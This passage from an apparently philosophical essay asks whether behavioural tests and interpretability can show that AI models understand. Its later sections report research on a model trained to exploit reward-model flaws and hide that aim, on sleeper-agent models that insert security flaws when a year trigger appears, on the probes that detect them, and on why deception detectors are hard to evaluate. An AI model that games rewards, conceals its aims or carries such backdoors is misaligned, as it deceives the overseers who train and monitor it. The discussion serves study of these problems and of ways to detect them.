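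In the best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, which it recognised when asked. They say that no human would give this pattern of answers. That seems too strong, since amateur poets often write a bad line and notice the problem afterwards. The frequency of such mistakes is surprising, though, in models that define the concepts so well.

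In another test, models produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 32% of cases, compared with under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. A strange but stable idea of a concept wouldn't produce so many contradictions, so GPT-4o's problem was partly inconsistency. The reasoning models were much more consistent on this test, but they did no better than the others overall in a broader automated check, where models wrote and graded their own follow-up questions.

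All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have replaced them several times since, so the error rates are poor evidence about current models. The argument about keystones applies to models of any date, because it concerns what an exam written for people can establish about something that isn't a person.

The failures also count against the idea that these models were perfect deceivers, since a perfect deceiver would have classified the sonnets correctly too. Mancoridis and colleagues found the failures with ordinary behavioural tests that asked for something other than a definition. They define understanding a concept as having the correct interpretation of it, f*, and an interpretation is only a pattern of answers. A model that matched f* on every possible question would therefore understand the concept by their definition, so their framework can expose an imperfect imitation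 of understanding but can't distinguish a perfect one from understanding itself.

### Longer Turing tests

In a Turing test, the judges make up their questions as they go, so memorised answers are of little use. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Jones and Bergen have since repeated their five-minute experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. The language models in this table all had instructions to play a humanlike character.

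| | Picked as human after 5 minutes | Picked as human after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | 56% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

Giving judges three times as long made no difference to LLaMa's score. GPT-5 scored lower, which could be due to the extra time or to the change of model. Judges did get better at spotting ELIZA, as expected, since the program quickly runs out of tricks.

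Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but weren't so good at working out how to do so, since they did much worse without a character written by the researchers. Segersven and Henttonen tried leaving that work to ChatGPT 5.2. They gave it the same description of the game that the human players received, asked it to write its own instructions, and added only a rule about answer length. It played in Finnish with those instructions and passed.

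But the standard for passing was lenient. The model passed if the judges' final accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, and with only 36 games, it could have passed even if 23 judges had been right and 13 wrong. The actual result was much closer to chance, but so few games leave a wide margin of error.

Passing as human is harder for machines in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and human judges classified about 73% of the recorded dialogues correctly.

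A mathematics benchmark contains questions about mathematics, but developers can prepare for them. The Turing test has nearly the opposite weakness, because most of a judge's questions are small talk, although nobody can prepare for all of them. Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". A better test of intelligence would require something difficult that nobody could have prepared.

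### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved mathematical problem meets that description, because no one has an answer to store. In 2026, AI systems solved some very famous ones.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and cleverer arrangements give somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum always grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

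The human share was larger in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

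Neither result could have come from contamination in the ordinary sense. For less famous problems, someone has to check that the answer is new. A commenter under Leiter Reports quotes a January 2026 paper on AI solutions to other problems posed by Erdős. It reports that at least four earlier AI-assisted solutions turned out to be in the literature already, and that an offhand remark in a 1981 article had settled another problem, apparently without its authors noticing. According to the 2026 paper, the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions its system solved. By contrast, experts had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years.

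In the same discussion in February, another commenter argued that language models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen. He saw no evidence that they could produce original proofs, but the proofs they produced in 2026 provide it. A different commenter had already doubted that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation was much use, because a language model's inputs can vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the range of its examples.

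A system that produces a correct and new proof can't be faking the proof itself, because a proof in which every step is valid is a real proof, however it was produced. Readers of a Turing test transcript have to trust the judge who chose the questions, but anyone can run a Lean proof through the checker without trusting the person or machine that wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is much less work than following 17 million lines.

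A company could still give a false impression of whose ability produced the result. In Block's example, Jones played brilliant chess by relaying grandmasters' moves. Alpöge, by contrast, had no proof to relay. But he guided the approach, so the result shows what he and Claude could do together, and we don't know how far Claude would have got alone. OpenAI's disproof is better evidence about a model's own ability.

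A single success also doesn't show how reliable an ability is. If a company tries its system on a thousand open problems and announces only the three it solves, we learn that the system can sometimes solve open problems, but we can't estimate how often without knowing about the other 997. Selective reporting can exaggerate a system's reliability, but it can't produce a valid proof by luck, because every step has to be right.

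Whether the system understands its proof in Searle's sense is still an open question. Searle would say that a man following rules in a room could write out the same lines of Lean without knowing what a prime number is. The new results make some explanations that don't involve understanding much less likely, including recitation, paraphrase and shortcuts in the questions. Anyone who still thinks the results can be explained without understanding has to describe a process that finds proofs mathematicians couldn't find, and then say what that process lacks.

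If "understanding mathematics" means being able to use mathematical ideas correctly in new situations, these systems probably have a good deal of it, though they might still misapply a simple idea. GPT-4o's mistakes with rhymes show that a model's abilities can be uneven in ways that would be odd in a person, and one proof in number theory is little evidence of how the same model handles sonnets.

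### The dispute over human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, before either of those proofs, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AI already has general intelligence. They use a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. They think we should judge machines as we judge each other, from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and that the evidence accumulates across tests even though no single test is conclusive.

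Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level work in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people make. In February, the four researchers judged that language models had reached the first two levels. The Riemann proof looks like a candidate for the third, although Alpöge shares the credit.

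They also reject several common requirements for general intelligence. They say it doesn't require perfection, because people make mistakes and have false memories. It doesn't require a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They also argue that it doesn't require having one's own goals, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked.

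They rely on behaviour even to decide whether a system has a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things work. According to a passage that a commenter quotes under Daily Nous' report on the article, the system only has to be able to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's table of stored conversations can answer those questions for an hour, so it would have a world model by this standard. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the standard.

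In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that even impressive success at individual tasks isn't enough to establish general intelligence, and that the four researchers reach their conclusion by changing what the term has historically meant. His objection has some merit. Another commenter on Daily Nous points out that the researchers define general intelligence by the tasks people can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. But general intelligence is a vague idea, and Marcus's objection works better against the label than against the evidence, since a reader can refuse to call the models generally intelligent and still accept everything the researchers' article says they can do.

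Besides discussing the lookup table, Maudlin replies that where a system came from affects what we should infer from its behaviour. In a grocery store, he can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If he knew that many people were making fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. When a person says something clever, we know that a human brain produced it, probably without help from a phone. When a language model says the same thing, we know that a large team of engineers built the system, and that it didn't grow up or go to school. Maudlin calls taking this into account proper reasoning, not bias. He would draw the inference more readily for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

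He is right about this, for the same reason that a tester's prior odds should depend on how developers made a system. Still, knowing about the fake fruit doesn't make every sign of real fruit worthless. Someone who carves wax apples copies their colour and shape, so those stop being good evidence, but taste still is, because wax doesn't taste like apple. Similarly, a language model's fluency should count for little, but a correct proof that it can't have copied should count for much more. The February article is weaker for lumping so many kinds of evidence together, and Maudlin's reply is weaker for discounting them all for the same reason.

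How a model was trained can also suggest where to look for its weaknesses. On Leiter Reports, the philosopher Brian Leiter mentions a finding by law professors that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models' training on written opinions, which leave out many of the real reasons for a decision. If he is right, a high score on a law exam is weak evidence of how well a model would decide real cases.

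A reader of Daily Nous asked Maudlin whether a system that works very differently from a human could count as intelligent just because its results are so good. He answered: "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." For him, attributing intelligence to others means believing that they do something appropriately similar to what we do. He also says that we don't understand how we do it. That makes his standard very hard to apply to a machine, because we would be comparing the machine with a process we can't describe.

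Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, writes that we have no explanation other than intelligence for people's intelligent behaviour, but that training to predict the next piece of text is already a sufficient explanation for a language model's. In his view, showing that a machine is intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

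No machine could meet that requirement, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail it too. Vannacci's argument also resembles Stalker's against Moor, and Moor's answer, that explanations in terms of mechanism and of thought can both be true, still applies. "It predicts text" describes what the training rewarded, much as "it helped our ancestors to reproduce" describes what natural selection rewarded in brains, and neither phrase explains how the resulting system works out an answer. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

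## Can looking inside a system settle what behaviour cannot?

A tester who can open the one-button machine can look for the counter instead of pressing the button for 585 years. Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs, but the developers of an AI system can see far more. A language model produces each piece of text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its developers can record every number in that calculation, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain.

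Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal processes produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might succeed where tests fail. Two models can give the same answers even though one uses a general rule and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions. Their answers will probably differ on some later question, and inspecting the models might reveal the shortcut before anyone asks it. Barez and colleagues also warn that many researchers hold a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's workings makes it safer.

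### A table or a method?

The clearest example comes from clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%.

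A clock with 113 hours has only 12,769 sums, so a tester could try them all. Even then, she couldn't tell from the answers whether the finished network adds or looks up each sum in a table, because both methods would get every sum right. She could rule out the table if she knew which sums the network had trained on, but outsiders often don't know that.

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights, the numbers that training had set, and worked out its method.

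1. The network turns each number into an angle, so that 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn.
2. It adds the angles using a formula from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and the matching formula for sines.
3. It scores each possible answer, c, by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine is largest when that angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is right.

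A full turn ends where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113. One circle isn't precise enough, because the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score about 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores, since only the right answer scores well on all five.

The researchers checked this account by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. They disabled the adding mechanism to see how well the network did from memory, then disabled everything else to see how well the mechanism did alone. The mechanism formed before the network's accuracy on unseen sums peaked, and the final improvement came as training cleared away the memorised answers. For a while, inspecting the network gave a better idea of what it was learning than its test scores did.

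### How a language model adds

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized language models add in a similar way, with numbers arranged along a helix. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found a less tidy method. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

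The model adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. It estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. It also computes the last digit separately, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these results give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the features behind its answer were the same as before. A model learns to explain addition from people's explanations and learns to add by getting sums right, so its explanation needn't match its method. People can be wrong about how they do things too, but an examiner who hoped to check the model's understanding by asking how it got the answer would have heard a good explanation of a method it hadn't used.

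The step from 6 and 9 to 5 is a row of a table that the model has memorised, as most adults have. The model also uses this row in places that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, it correctly predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. It seems to have added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, although a reader would probably assume that it had memorised the reference. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

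An inspection can also suggest which behavioural test to try. In another example, the model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it couldn't calculate the cosine. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, and its internal features suggested that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. The researchers then changed the user's answer, and the model's working changed to fit. Anyone could have run that test without looking inside the model, but they would have needed a reason to think of it.

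### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. One comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by taking the position of a pixel and giving its colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, visitors chose the parents, and the site produced a new generation with small variations. After many generations, visitors had bred a picture of a skull.

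Kumar and colleagues then took a network with an equivalent layout, gave it random weights and trained it to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The two skulls look identical. Each pixel is in effect a test question and its colour the answer, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour.

The researchers could also draw a picture of what each internal unit computes. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork, and the skull doesn't become symmetrical until the last layer.

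As a result, changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but the picture still looks like a skull. Changing any one weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way, usually breaking its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples in the paper to show both networks at their best, and they published all the others.

They call the trained skull an "imposter" and conclude that the network doesn't understand the symmetry of what it draws. They suspect that large models may have the same problem, which they call fractured entangled representation. A model might have separate mechanisms for a single skill, such as counting, and those mechanisms might interfere with unrelated skills. They expect such a model to be worse at learning, creative work and unfamiliar problems.

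The skulls support only part of this. Since the networks agree at every pixel, knowing how they differ inside can't help predict a wrong answer to any question. It helps predict what will happen when somebody changes the weights, which matters much more for a system that will go on learning than for one that is finished. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a similar distinction between representations that match in their observed outputs and those that also match when someone intervenes. Neither network seems to understand skulls, because neither has any information about heads or bones.

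For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd behaviour. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. The researchers admit that it may have learnt either a single way to count or enough separate ways to cover the common cases, and its correct answers don't show which.

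Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, provide some evidence that more regular internal patterns help a network with new problems. They added a second network that tries to compress and rebuild the first one's internal patterns, and they penalised the first network when the rebuilding went badly. A network trained this way drew a Picbreeder butterfly almost perfectly and had more regular internal patterns. They also tried the method on a small network, built like a language model, that was learning to divide in clock arithmetic with 97 hours. With the method, it typically reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps. The ordinary network also reached that accuracy, so the result shows that regular internal patterns can speed up learning in one small task, but not that an inspector could compare two finished models and tell which would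 cope better with something new.

### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

Researchers often look inside a large model with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from the model's internal activity. Beckmann and Queloz describe the use of probes on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves and never shown a board. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares, and the probes classified each square almost perfectly as empty, belonging to the player about to move or belonging to the opponent.

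That alone doesn't show that the network uses a board. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a model represents something from whether it uses that representation to produce its output. A probe can test only whether the representation exists. Similarly, a doctor might be able to read a patient's age from an X-ray, even though the body doesn't use the bones as a record of age. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation, researchers altered its internal record of a piece and found that its predicted moves became legal for the altered board, even when they were illegal on the real one.

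Probes can also mislead when they fail. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model was good enough at a task to choose between two actions, but a probe couldn't find the information the researchers were looking for. They warn that this doesn't prove the model had no internal representation of it. They also compared the probe with a simple method that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice. That method was right 19.5% of the time and the probe 2%. If the probe had beaten chance, a researcher who compared it only with chance might have credited the model's internals with information that was available in the text.

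A more serious difficulty is that several explanations can fit the same internals. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could fit its internal workings, even under tests of cause and effect. So looking inside a system doesn't always remove the problem that behavioural testers face. As a modest response, the paper discusses accepting an explanation if it helps people predict or control the network, even if it isn't the only one that fits.

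Large models also tend to use many methods at once. Besides its record of the board, Othello-GPT has narrow rules for particular squares, and it seems to use that record less near the end of a game. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. In one case, researchers found a mechanism that correctly handled the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to whether the statements sounded plausible could override it. Someone who finds a good mechanism in a model therefore still has to check that it controls the answer in the case that matters.

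### Looking for a hidden aim

The researchers at Anthropic also examined a model that their colleagues had given a hidden aim. Developers often use another AI system, called a reward model, to grade a model in training. The colleagues had the model read invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a poem a higher score if it ends with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit others, including the one about poems, although nobody had trained it to.

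The researchers found a feature inside the model for these supposed mistakes. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested with the model in its role as an assistant, whatever the subject, but in only one when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. In one example, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model had learnt not to mention its aim, but the researchers had the advantage of knowing what to look for and could measure how much the aim influenced what the model wrote.

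A detector would have to work without that advantage. Barez and colleagues report a 2024 result on models known as sleeper agents. Researchers had trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Other researchers then built a probe that used a model's internal activity to detect whether the trigger had set off the bad behaviour. Its AUROC was above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect score.

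That accuracy is excellent, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew the trigger, so they could correctly label as many examples as they liked. The probe also detected whether the trigger had worked, so it is more useful as an alarm while a model is in use than as a test before release, when the trigger may never come up. Deception may also be rare, like the burglars in the example of the barking dog. If the alarm caught 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 was deceptive, there would be about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

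### Checking a deception detector

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have suitable examples for testing a deception detector and will find them hard to get. They focus on strategic deception, the most important kind to detect, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires some examples that researchers know to be deceptive and others that they know to be honest.

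One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learnt that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs acts on what he expects his opponent to believe. The sleeper agents may be more like the dog, with the year triggering a trained response. If so, the probe's accuracy shows that it can detect that kind of response, but it might miss a model that was planning to deceive.

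Another difficulty is that models readily play parts. In one widely used set of tests, the model plays a secret service agent whose instructions encourage it to hide the truth when the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it wrote the scene as a novelist would, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write such instructions, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. An actor who lies on stage isn't deceiving the audience, so a detector that did not flag the reply as deceptive might be right.

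It can also be unclear what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then insisted that it was, and they found it hard to make it say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They conclude that the first instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be testing the lie detector against a wrong label.

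Sometimes reading more of the model's output is enough to tell whether it is trying to deceive. In a test meant to produce deception, the user claims that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help him build a weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3, a Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose to hinder him, which suggests that it was not trying to deceive him.

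In all these examples, the researchers decided whether the model was deceiving anyone by looking at more of its behaviour: how it wrote, what it said when they questioned it, and what it did under slightly different instructions. That is sensible, but it makes testing a detector circular. People want a detector because a skilled deceiver's behaviour might give nothing away. If researchers can label an example only when behaviour reveals the deception, they can check the detector only on cases where they didn't need it. Success on those cases doesn't show that it would work when behaviour reveals nothing.

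Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that such a plan usually makes it clear that the example should be labelled deceptive. But a detector tested only on these examples might be responding to the written plan, which a person could read without a detector.

Researchers may be able to escape this circle. The doctors in Putnam's polio example started with labels based on symptoms and corrected them after the virus was discovered. Researchers could do the same with deception if the obvious cases and the hidden ones shared an internal cause. The doctors had good evidence of a shared cause, but nobody yet has similar evidence that a model playing a lying secret agent and a model hiding a real aim share the relevant workings.

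When developers plant an aim through training, as Anthropic's researchers did, they can label the model's aim without relying entirely on its behaviour, because they know what they rewarded. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising, but point out that it can be just as hard to tell what such a model believes and wants as it is with any other model. Anthropic's model did go beyond the tricks it had practised, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of habits. A detector that recognised this planted aim might still miss one that arose by accident.

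### Which processes would count as understanding?

Even if researchers overcame these practical problems and could explain every step of a model's work, some philosophers would say they still didn't know whether the model understands anything. Searle and his critics agreed about every step he carried out in the Chinese room, but not about whether anything in it understood Chinese. Block believed that whether a system is intelligent depends on its internal processing, but he couldn't say much about which kinds of processing qualify.

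Beckmann and Queloz accept that findings about a model's internals are evidence about understanding only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Their theory starts from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, for example when one feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in photographs. It understands the state of the world if it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a rule that connects them, as the clock network did.

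Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a computer model of the climate. The climate program may contain no item labelled "jet stream", but a suitable classifier could find jet streams in its numbers, and nobody would say that the program understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT's internal board is easy to read, resembles a real board in its layout, and affects the moves. These are good reasons to think that the network has and uses something like a map. But a car's satnav does too, and people disagree about whether that amounts to even a little understanding.

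Researchers can use the same finding to support opposite conclusions. Kumar and colleagues cite Claude's rough estimate of 36 + 59 as a sign of fractured knowledge, because the model uses a collection of shortcuts where one proper method would do. Beckmann and Queloz also call the method a bag of tricks, but they compare the part that handles last digits to the way people carry when they add. Both groups rely on the same research and agree about what the model does. They disagree about how unified a method has to be to count as understanding, and more measurements of the model would not settle that.

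Inspection can rule out particular rival explanations, even though the objection is right about understanding in general. The clock network doesn't get its answers from a table of 12,769 sums, so anyone who suspected it had memorised them was wrong, and can admit this without adopting any theory of the mind. Similarly, the change from 1995 to 1998 is strong evidence that Claude didn't simply recall the date of *Polymer*.

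Researchers can sometimes do this for much larger parts of a model. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised weights made models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but left most of their logical reasoning intact. If a model kept its score on a reasoning benchmark after such an operation, recitation would be a poor explanation of the score, and a tester could lower the prior probability she gives to that kind of trick.

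Ruling out rival explanations works best for abilities, because people can often list the ways to fake an ability and say what each would look like inside. It is much harder for feelings. Putnam's imaginary scientists could read the super-super-spartans' brain waves, but some waves contained complaints of pain and others contained denials. To know which to trust, the scientists would have needed to know what makes a brain wave a sincere thought.
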